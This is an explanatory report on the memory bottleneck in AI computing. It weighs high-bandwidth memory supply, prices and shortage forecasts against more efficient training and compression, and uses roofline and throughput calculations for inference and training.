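# New memory technology and more efficient training as ways around AI's computing bottleneck

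## What limits AI computing, and two ways around the limit

AI computing means training and running artificial-intelligence models on specialised processors, which large developers install by the hundred thousand. Leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, according to the research institute Epoch AI's primer *What you need to know about AI chips*. Since 2025 the scarcest component has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Memory that is faster, larger or easier to make could ease the shortage, as could methods that achieve the same capability with less memory or computing. How much either could help depends on which resources a model uses and which of them runs out first.

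### What training and running a model consume

A language model learns a large set of numbers, called weights, during training and must read them from memory whenever it runs. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's openly released Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

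Pre-training is the first stage of setting a model's weights. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token. For Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

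In reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase of training, the model might write fifty solutions to a mathematics problem. A program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. Because the model has to generate all those attempts, this phase has the same limits as everyday use.

Everyday use of a model, which engineers call inference, has two phases. Suppose a user pastes in a long contract and asks a question about it. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole contract at once, so the processor can do a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches. In the second, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often limited by compute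 and decode as limited by memory.

Nvidia's Rubin processor carries up to 288 GB of HBM and can read up to 22 terabytes from it per second, according to Jon Peddie Research, a firm of graphics-chip analysts. To generate one token for one user, it must read all 140 GB of Llama 3 70B's weights, which takes at least 6.4 milliseconds. This limits that user's output to about 160 tokens a second, however fast the processor can calculate. Serving many users together raises total output, because the processor can use each read of the weights for all of them.

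It does not help with the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model refer back to earlier text. Every conversation has its own. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, at two bytes per number, as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads (the units in each layer that store results), d the quantity of numbers per head and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the model stores two lists, the keys and the values. For Llama 3 70B the cache comes to 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. Four users with conversations of the longer kind would need more memory for their caches than for the model.

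Memory therefore imposes two separate limits, capacity (how much it holds) and bandwidth (how much it delivers per second). Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so their size raises the capacity they need more than the bandwidth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese developer's models, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any token. It needs only modest reading and arithmetic per token for a model of that size, but all 1.6 trillion weights must be stored where the processors can access them.

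A model too large for one chip's memory must be split across several. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which at 746 GB needs at least three chips of 288 GB. The links between chips then become another limit. During decode the messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on each message matters more than how much data the link can carry. On a larger scale, Nvidia describes the data centre, rather than a single server, as the unit of compute for its Rubin platform.

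AI computing takes electricity and money. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. According to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. Chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

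### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is sold as a single product but assembled from parts made in different factories. The logic die, at the centre, is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic; Rubin has two. HBM stacks surround it. Each stack is a pile of DRAM chips, the standard fast working memory of computers, with wiring that runs vertically through the pile. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, has six stacks around its logic die, and the common versions ship with five of them switched on, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

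A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins these parts. Leading AI chips use a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS, which places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the die and the memory. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

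Memory has improved a great deal, but more slowly than arithmetic. In Ma and Patterson's comparison of HBM generations, a 2013 stack held at most 4 gibibytes (about 4.3 GB) and delivered 128 GB per second, while the 2026 generation allows 64 gibibytes and about 2,000 GB per second. But between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors on high-precision numbers rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

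### Why only one limit matters at a time

An input is the binding constraint when its shortage limits output now, so that more of any other input adds little. Increasing the supply of that input raises output only until another input runs short. Suppose a chipmaker's suppliers can deliver enough logic dies for 100 chips a month, memory for 80 and packaging for 120. The chipmaker can finish only 80 chips a month, and 25% more logic dies would not change that. Increasing the memory supply by 50%, to enough for 120 chips, would raise output only to 100, because logic dies would then run out first.

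The bottleneck in AI chip production has already shifted once. According to Epoch AI's data on components, packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarce part.

The same logic holds inside a single chip, where engineers express it as the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the software performs per byte it reads. On Rubin's advertised figures (50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at very low numerical precision, and 22 × 10¹² bytes per second), a program must perform roughly 2,300 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit. Prefill on a 10,000-token contract performs about 10,000 operations per byte of weights, while decode for a single user performs about one.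 Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would therefore shorten the time it takes to read the contract, but not the time it takes to write the answer.

Counting FLOP alone can therefore be misleading. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents (programs that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold.

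The rule is strictest over short periods. Given time, designers can substitute one input for another. For example, they can put less memory on each chip, or make users wait slightly longer so that each reading of the model's weights serves more of them. These substitutions mean that a shortage raises costs before it stops work.

### Two routes around it

One way around the limit is to build hardware that supplies more of the scarce resource. Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research, each addressing a different limit: stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of HBM, processing placed close to the memory, memory stacked directly on logic, and links with less delay. Flash stacks would hold far more weights, but they could not fully replace HBM because flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin each read.

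The other way around the limit is to use methods that need less memory or computation. Some reduce the memory needed to run a model. Storing each of Llama 3 70B's weights in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink them from 140 GB to 35 GB, at some risk to accuracy. Others reduce the computation needed for training through better algorithms, better data, or distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

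More efficient training also frees memory, because every AI chip comes with its own HBM. A training method that needs a third of the compute releases two-thirds of the chips, along with their memory, for other work. Memory savings help in fewer cases. They help decoding a good deal but may do almost nothing for a pre-training run already limited by arithmetic speed.

### Measuring a gain

Researchers compare different kinds of improvement by converting them into training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model being improved and C′ is the estimated training compute needed to reach the same performance without the improvement. If the improved model matches an ordinary one trained with five times the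 compute, the gain is 5.

Each estimated gain applies only to the test used to measure it. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. More pre-training compute tends to improve performance broadly, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark is usually worth less than five times the compute.

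The gain from a new method can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with C. A small experiment predicts the benefit in a large model if f is constant, but not if the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that f changes with C. In the paper's experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A trial at the smaller scale would therefore have underestimated the transformer's benefit at the larger scale, and would overestimate the benefit of a method whose gain shrinks with scale.

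A one-off gain also differs from a faster yearly rate. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter describes an innovation as shifting the curve that relates compute to capability, so that developers reach the old level with less compute or a higher level with the same amount. A single threefold gain shifts the curve once, and progress then continues at its former pace. The effect is different if methods had been cutting the compute needed threefold every year, a figure chosen for illustration, and began to cut it fourfold. The extra benefit is only a third after one year, but it compounds and passes the one-off threefold gain in just under four years. Yearly rates are themselves made up of many single innovations, so a new method adds to the trend only if it exceeds what the trend would have delivered anyway.

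A one-off gain translates into time. If compute grows r-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g in ln(g)/ln(r) years, so a gain of g is worth

months of growth = 12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 edition). At that rate, a threefold gain is worth about 8 months of growth (12 × ln 3/ln 5). Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold a year, which gives a range of 7.4 to 9.5 months.

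Growth may not stay that fast. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster by using their rising revenue and funding to take a larger share of the world's computing, but Epoch AI points out that once that share is large, their growth would follow chip production more closely. At the slower rate, the same gain would equal a much longer period of growth.

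| One-off gain | Months of growth at 5× a year | Months of growth at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 2× | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 3× | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| 10× | 17.2 | 30.2 |

All these figures assume that compute is the binding constraint. For an improvement in memory, r is the growth rate of memory supply. Improving an input that is not scarce saves almost no time, however large the improvement.

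### Four questions, and the evidence on them

Four questions settle how much any candidate matters, whether it is a new memory chip or a new way of training:

- Which constraint does it relieve?
- By how much does it relieve it?
- At what scale has anyone shown it to work?
- How soon could it be in wide use?

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Supply and price data show which component is scarce, but only after it has become scarce. Calculations from a chip's bandwidth and a model's size give the most that a change could gain, and real systems gain less. Prototypes and simulations test whether new hardware works at all. Product plans give release dates, which companies often miss.

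Controlled experiments are the best guide to cause because the researcher changes one thing at a time, but most use models far smaller than commercial ones. Statistics on released models cover the full range of sizes but combine the effects of better algorithms, better data and bigger budgets. Case histories, of which there are only a handful, show how long earlier breakthroughs took to spread and whether demand for chips fell afterwards. Forecasts are the most direct evidence on timing, but they also depend the most on the forecaster's judgement.

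## What supply and price data show

Epoch AI's estimates are the best public record of which component limits AI chip production. They cover every quarter from early 2024 to late 2025 and give the share of the world's HBM, CoWoS packaging and advanced logic that went to the American chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

### Which component ran short, and when

Companies do not publish these figures, so Epoch AI derives them. It infers how many chips each designer made from revenue, estimated prices and inventories, then uses the chips' specifications and typical defect rates to work out how much of each component they needed. It divides that amount by estimated world supply to get the share. Factories make a chip's logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so Epoch AI shifts its supply figures to match. To get a 90% interval for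 each estimate, it runs the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range.

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. (Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips.) As capacity grew, the designers' share fell to 80–85%.

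HBM became harder to get as packaging became easier to get. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM supply went to buyers other than the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new American export controls. The controls then closed off the Chinese market, but the four designers were moving to chips with much more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the earlier H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using almost the entire supply. Epoch AI estimates that their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs grew from roughly half in early 2024 to about two-thirds in late 2025.

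Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for over 90% of both HBM and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. The high HBM share does not prove a shortage, because hardly anyone outside AI uses HBM and AI companies would take most of it even in a glut. The contrast with logic is more informative. Designers can get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they must wait for new capacity to get more HBM because there are almost no other buyers to outbid.

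The HBM figure is also less certain than the packaging figure. Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars and bases the market's size on Micron's public statements ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025), so an error in the assumed price would change the share. In about 5% of its simulations for 2025, the four designers use more HBM than the world produced.

Designers' choices are stronger evidence that memory is the binding constraint. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, relays claims that Nvidia may use HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 in its planned Rubin Ultra processor. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM chips would be enough for 50% more processors. The memory would also cost 10% to 20% more per bit in 2027, because each stack needs its own base die regardless of how many layers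 it has. A company short of logic dies would have little reason to make that trade. Nvidia has not announced the change, but according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*, SK Hynix's managers explained requests for fewer layers on their October earnings call as a way for customers to build more processors from a limited amount of HBM.

### Why the supply of HBM grows slowly

Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area of the same capacity of DDR5, the current standard DRAM for PCs and servers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* attributes the difference to the way HBM gets its speed, which is by running many sections of a chip, called banks, in parallel. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, compared with 32 on a DDR5 chip, and the additional data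 paths, power lines and vertical connections take up space. Sreeramaneni said the gap grows with each generation and that Micron could not close it without giving up performance.

Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, but a wafer of HBM yields only a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5. A maker that moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM therefore reduces its total output in bits by almost 7%. Makers are already shifting production on a large scale. A Samsung executive told Reuters in September that HBM could account for nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

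Taller stacks are also more likely to fail, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of surviving assembly (an illustrative figure), 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks.

These difficulties were raising costs well before the price surge of 2026. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's cost per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the cost of DDR4, an older kind of ordinary DRAM, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser chips. Density is also improving more slowly. Makers used to quadruple the capacity of a DRAM chip every three to six years, but quadrupling the capacity of 2014's 8-gigabit chips will take more than ten. Ma and Patterson expect the costs of HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging in the long term, even though the 2026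 surge raised the price of both.

New factories take at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an analysis by CIGI, a Canadian think tank. 杨 (2026) reported in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* that SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4. Its first factory at Yongin, in South Korea, will begin to add output in 2027. But the company's managers warned on the October call that more factories would not bring an equal increase in supply, because HBM takes up a growing share of production and finer manufacturing processes now add fewer bits than they used to.

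IDC (2026), a market research firm, cites "deliberate supply discipline" among the major producers as a second cause of the shortage, after AI demand. If producers are limiting output by choice, they could reverse that decision sooner than they could solve a manufacturing problem, though new capacity would still take years to build.

Estimates of the size of the gap vary widely. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites a forecast that supply will meet about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. He also reports that makers need to raise output by about 12% a year to close the gap, and that the research firm Counterpoint expects only 7.5%. These figures cannot all describe the same market, because falling short by 4.5 percentage points a year for two years would leave supply about 8% below demand, not 40%. The growth rates probably refer to memory as a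 whole, which has a much milder shortage than HBM.

### What prices add

Epoch AI's component series stops at the end of 2025, so prices are the main evidence for 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third. After those nine months, prices were about three and a half times their starting level. IT之家 gives steeper rises of about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third, which would put prices at nearly five times their starting level. In both sets of figures, the increases shrank during the year.

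Slower price increases do not yet show that supply has caught up. According to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, which reports data from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, nearly half of fourth-quarter DRAM purchases are under long-term contracts that cap the price. Makers of PCs and phones are also close to the most they can pay. TrendForce still expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM, and 15% to 20% with HBM included.

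Reports differ on how much more HBM costs than ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware puts HBM's price per bit at five times that of DDR5, while Engadget puts the premium at roughly 30%. The rise in ordinary DRAM prices explains much of the difference. Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, a Turkish news report, gives the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip as about $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, or $0.54 and $3 per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). HBM4 would then cost 1 to 1.8 times as much as DDR5 did in September 2026, so the fivefold figure fits only the older DDR5 price.

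HBM takes three times the silicon per bit, so at these prices a wafer of DDR5 would bring in between 1.6 and 3 times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM4. The comparison is rough, because it compares a 2026 price with a 2027 forecast and applies Micron's silicon ratio to the whole industry. But it suggests that makers no longer have a clear financial reason to convert more lines to HBM unless its price rises or ordinary DRAM becomes cheaper. Easing the shortage of ordinary DRAM could therefore also increase the supply of HBM for AI companies.

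Flash memory, by contrast, is becoming plentiful. In late November TrendForce forecast an oversupply in 2027, with contract prices flat or down by up to 5% in the first quarter and falling from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Designs that replace some HBM with stacked flash would draw on this supply, although they would still need a new manufacturing process.

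### When the shortage might end

The 2030 date often given for the end of the memory shortage comes from SK Hynix and its parent, SK Group. The group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has predicted a shortage through 2030. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave a similar date in July, on the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). SK Hynix (2026) then included the forecast in its October results, citing the difficulty of advanced manufacturing and the time needed to build factories. News coverage such as *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) repeats the forecast without adding an independent estimate.

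The main forecast of an earlier end to the memory shortage comes from TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* and *Trendforce*, an article on the site of the Swiss electronics retailer Digitec, both contrast it with memory makers' statements.

| Date (2026) | Who made the forecast | What they expect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | HBM shortage through 2027 | Epoch AI |
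| June | IDC, market research firm | Shortage beyond 2027 in key segments, but not indefinitely | IDC |
| July | Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix | 2027 the worst year; shortage until about 2030 | Roach |
| September | Sanjay Mehrotra, chief executive of Micron | Tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026; no date for balance | Digitec |
| October | SK Hynix | Demand above supply through 2030 | SK Hynix |
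| November | Chen Ching-wen, chief executive of TeamGroup, which makes memory modules | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Sözcü |
| November | TrendForce, market research firm | Ordinary DRAM prices flat in late 2027, falling from early 2028 | Tom's Hardware |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. TrendForce forecasts the price of ordinary DRAM, whereas the makers refer to all memory, including HBM. Prices can level off while buyers still cannot get everything they want. But Digitec points out that a forecast of falling prices from early 2028 is hard to reconcile with Micron's expectation of a tighter market that year.

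Since the start of the fourth quarter, TrendForce has also seen companies along the supply chain reconsider their plans for 2027 and 2028. Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM, but North American ones took most of the supply they gave up. In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027 as server makers run down their stocks, smaller cloud companies invest less and export controls tighten.

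Both memory makers and their customers have a financial interest in what they say about the shortage. Predicting a long shortage helps a maker negotiate higher prices, and SK Hynix was negotiating multi-year contracts when it made its forecast. Jason Chen, the head of the PC maker Acer, has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, but Acer buys memory and would gain if buyers held out for lower prices. Signed contracts are better evidence than either side's predictions. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*.

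An HBM shortage through 2027 is therefore well supported, but the case for one lasting until 2030 rests mainly on a supplier's own forecast. A new memory technology that reaches volume production in 2029 would relieve a shortage if SK Hynix's forecast is right, but would enter a market where prices had been falling for a year if TrendForce's is right.

### The case for another glut

Memory shortages have a history of turning into gluts. Makers build factories when prices are high, the factories open together a few years later, and prices collapse if demand has slowed by then. Inventories peaked at 31 weeks of unsold memory in the first quarter of 2023, and conditions returned to normal only in 2024, according to *The Chip Insider* (2025), a newsletter from the chip research firm TechInsights. Less than three years after the peak, the newsletter described a major shortage.

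Opinion on HBM has changed even faster. In July 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 15* (2025) reported industry talk of excess HBM inventories and growing pressure on prices. Epoch AI later estimated that the four designers used nearly all the HBM produced in the second half of 2025. Specialists misjudged this market only months ahead, which is a reason to doubt any forecast for 2030.

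Some of the conditions for a new glut are in place. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, and finds that makers have brought their plans forward by more than six months. It also warns of double ordering, in which a buyer that fears a shortfall places the same order with several makers and later cancels what it does not need. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, but double orders could inflate that figure.

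However, the 50% rise in capacity that Counterpoint forecasts would not cause a glut if demand held up. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, measured in bits. Two years of growth at that rate would total about 56%, slightly more than the forecast rise in capacity.

Long-term contracts may soften a downturn in the memory market. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, argues that contracts fixing much of the supply in advance are, for now, replacing the old pattern of boom and bust. SK Hynix's agreements usually run for five years, with agreed price ranges and deposits that make it costly for a customer to withdraw. Counterpoint considers a gradual price decline unlikely for at least a year and a half because of such agreements. But they have not yet been through a downturn, and they offer less protection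 if the customer runs out of money.

### Logic, power and finance as the next limits

Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin and other new processors move to TSMC's more advanced 3-nanometre process. AI's 12% share for 2025 understates the risk, because it covers 3- to 5-nanometre production together, and most AI chips that year used 5-nanometre-class processes. If AI's use of these wafers doubled every year while total supply stayed the same, its share would reach 48% in 2027, and outbidding phone makers would be much harder. There is still little evidence of an actual shortage of 3-nanometre wafers.

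Power looks more like a constraint for 2028 than for 2027. SK Hynix's finance chief, Woo Hyun Kim, told investors that cloud companies' secured power capacity would grow by more than 100% in 2027, far faster than the supply of memory, according to 董. He was making a case for continued demand, so the figure may be generous. TrendForce says data centre construction could slow in 2028 because electricity supply is limited and because it expects American policy on data centres to become more cautious after the November midterm elections.

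Finance is harder to separate from memory, because expensive memory leaves less money for everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published in August, estimated that the large cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Memory would take 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would have about $105 for processors, buildings, power equipment and everything else except memory in 2026, but only about $95 in 2027, despite the larger total budget.

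That forecast now looks too high. In November, TrendForce projected that world sales would grow 69% for DRAM and 29% for flash in 2027, or about 56% for the two together. The August estimate implied that the cloud companies' spending on memory would more than double, which would require them to take a much larger share of the world's memory from other buyers.

By late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over 50% from their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending. Smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips may be the most exposed, because some depend on Nvidia for financing, and TrendForce thinks Nvidia may reduce it.

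If companies could not power or afford the processors that use HBM, demand for it would fall, ending the memory shortage and lowering HBM prices. New memory hardware would then be worth less, except where it saved electricity or money. Training methods that need less computing would keep more of their value, because they save power and money as well as memory.

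## What calculation says each route could yield

Researchers can calculate the most a new memory chip could gain before anyone builds it. These limits are fairly firm because they follow from the chip's published speeds and the cost of its parts. Training methods have no comparable calculated limit, and the usual argument that they could improve a great deal rests on a comparison with how people learn.

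### Operations per byte

The roofline rule caps a program's speed at the lesser of the chip's arithmetic speed, P, and its bandwidth times the program's operations per byte, B × I. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, call I the arithmetic intensity. Applying one weight to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight fills b bytes, and the chip uses each reading of the weights for n tokens, then

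I = 2n / b

The two limits meet where I equals P/B, which Patel and Singh call the critical intensity.

Rubin's critical intensity is about 2,300 operations per byte. With weights of half a byte each, every token processed adds four operations per byte read, so arithmetic becomes the limit only when about 570 tokens share each reading of the weights. A single 570-token prompt is enough in prefill, but decode would require about 570 simultaneous users because it processes one token per user at a time.

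Gholami and colleagues measured the effect in older models, running one input at a time on an Intel processor. GPT-2, which writes token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, although the two are about the same size and perform about the same number of operations. *FengHuang*, a 2025 Microsoft Research report by Li, Qu and colleagues, states that decode in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3, needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

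Users cannot share the KV cache, so adding users does not increase the number of operations per byte of cache. In many models, several attention heads (units that look back over earlier text) share one set of stored results. At two bytes per number, each head performs about one operation per byte, so eight heads sharing a set perform about eight, far below the critical intensity. Patel and Singh accordingly find that bandwidth limits this part of decode at any batch size.

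### Why pre-training mostly escapes the memory limit

Pre-training resembles prefill, because the developer already has all the text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports experiments in which each update to the weights used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 2.1 million in total. Even if 1,000 chips shared that work, each with its own copy of the model, every reading of the weights would serve about 2,100 tokens, so faster memory would do little for such a run.

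Training needs a lot of memory capacity because the chips must hold intermediate results from every layer until they have computed the update. Gholami and colleagues report that storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest can cut this memory use up to fivefold for about 20% more compute.

Reinforcement learning (RL) brings back the memory limit because it relies on decode. Dwarkesh Patel writes in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that, in a common method, the model generates hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. No user is waiting, so the developer can generate many attempts together, but each one needs its own KV cache. Ma and Patterson note that long chains of reasoning strain memory but do not measure how much of an RL run this affects.

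The effect on the whole run depends on how much of its time goes to generation. If that share is f, and better memory makes generation s times as fast, the run speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Doubling generation speed makes the run 1.33 times as fast if generation originally takes half of the run's time, and 1.67 times as fast if it takes 80%. Both shares are illustrative.

### Arithmetic has outrun memory for decades

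Gholami and colleagues tracked server hardware over about 20 years from 1998.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

A program that did just enough operations per byte to keep a chip busy at the start of the period would need to do about 600 times as many per byte to keep one busy at the end.

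William Wulf and Sally McKee anticipated the problem in 1995, when they coined the term "memory wall". Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store on the chip and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, fetching takes longer than computing, and a faster processor no longer helps.

These growth rates would widen the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth about 23-fold in a decade. Ma and Patterson's figures for 2012 to 2022 imply that it widened less than fivefold. Numerical precision probably explains much of the difference. Ma and Patterson count only 64-bit operations, whereas much of the growth in AI hardware came from switching to shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic alone with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability. Shorter numbers also take fewer bytes to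 read, so the faster growth rate overstates how much worse the bandwidth limit has become for programs that made the switch.

Memory capacity has also lagged. Li and colleagues calculate that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between Nvidia's V100 and GB200. But between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, operations per token fell about tenfold relative to the memory the model occupied, largely because newer models use a mixture of experts.

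### What better memory would do for one chip

This example shows how bandwidth and capacity each affect output. The chip has eight HBM4 stacks, each holding 48 GB and delivering 1,638 GB per second, the figures Ma and Patterson use, for a total of M = 384 GB of memory and B = 13,104 GB per second of bandwidth. It runs a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The weights take up W = 300 GB, and each user's KV cache takes up K = 5 GB. We assume the chip always reads at full speed and loses no time to anything else.

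The weights leave 84 GB free, enough for the caches of 16 users. To give each user one more token, the chip reads the weights once and all 16 caches, 380 GB in total, which takes 29 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets about 34 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 550. For n users, the general rule is

total tokens per second = n × B / (W + n × K), where n is at most (M − W) / K

| Change | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
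|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 34 | 550 |
| Double the bandwidth | 16 | 69 | 1,100 |
| Double the capacity | 93 | 17 | 1,590 |
| Double both | 93 | 34 | 3,190 |
| Halve each KV cache | 33 | 34 | 1,130 |
| Halve the weights | 46 | 34 | 1,590 |

Doubling the bandwidth makes every answer arrive twice as fast. Doubling the capacity raises total output more, because 93 users share each reading of the weights instead of 16, but each user waits twice as long for a token. Even with unlimited memory, output at the same bandwidth could only approach B/K, or about 2,600 tokens a second, because the caches would take up nearly all the reading time.

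Using software to halve the size of the weights gives the same total output as doubling memory capacity, without slowing any user down. Compression and new memory hardware therefore have similar potential in the table, as long as compression does not make the model worse.

Arithmetic is not the limit in any of these cases. If each weight takes up one byte, producing 1,590 tokens a second requires about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the weights, or 2% of Rubin's advertised peak.

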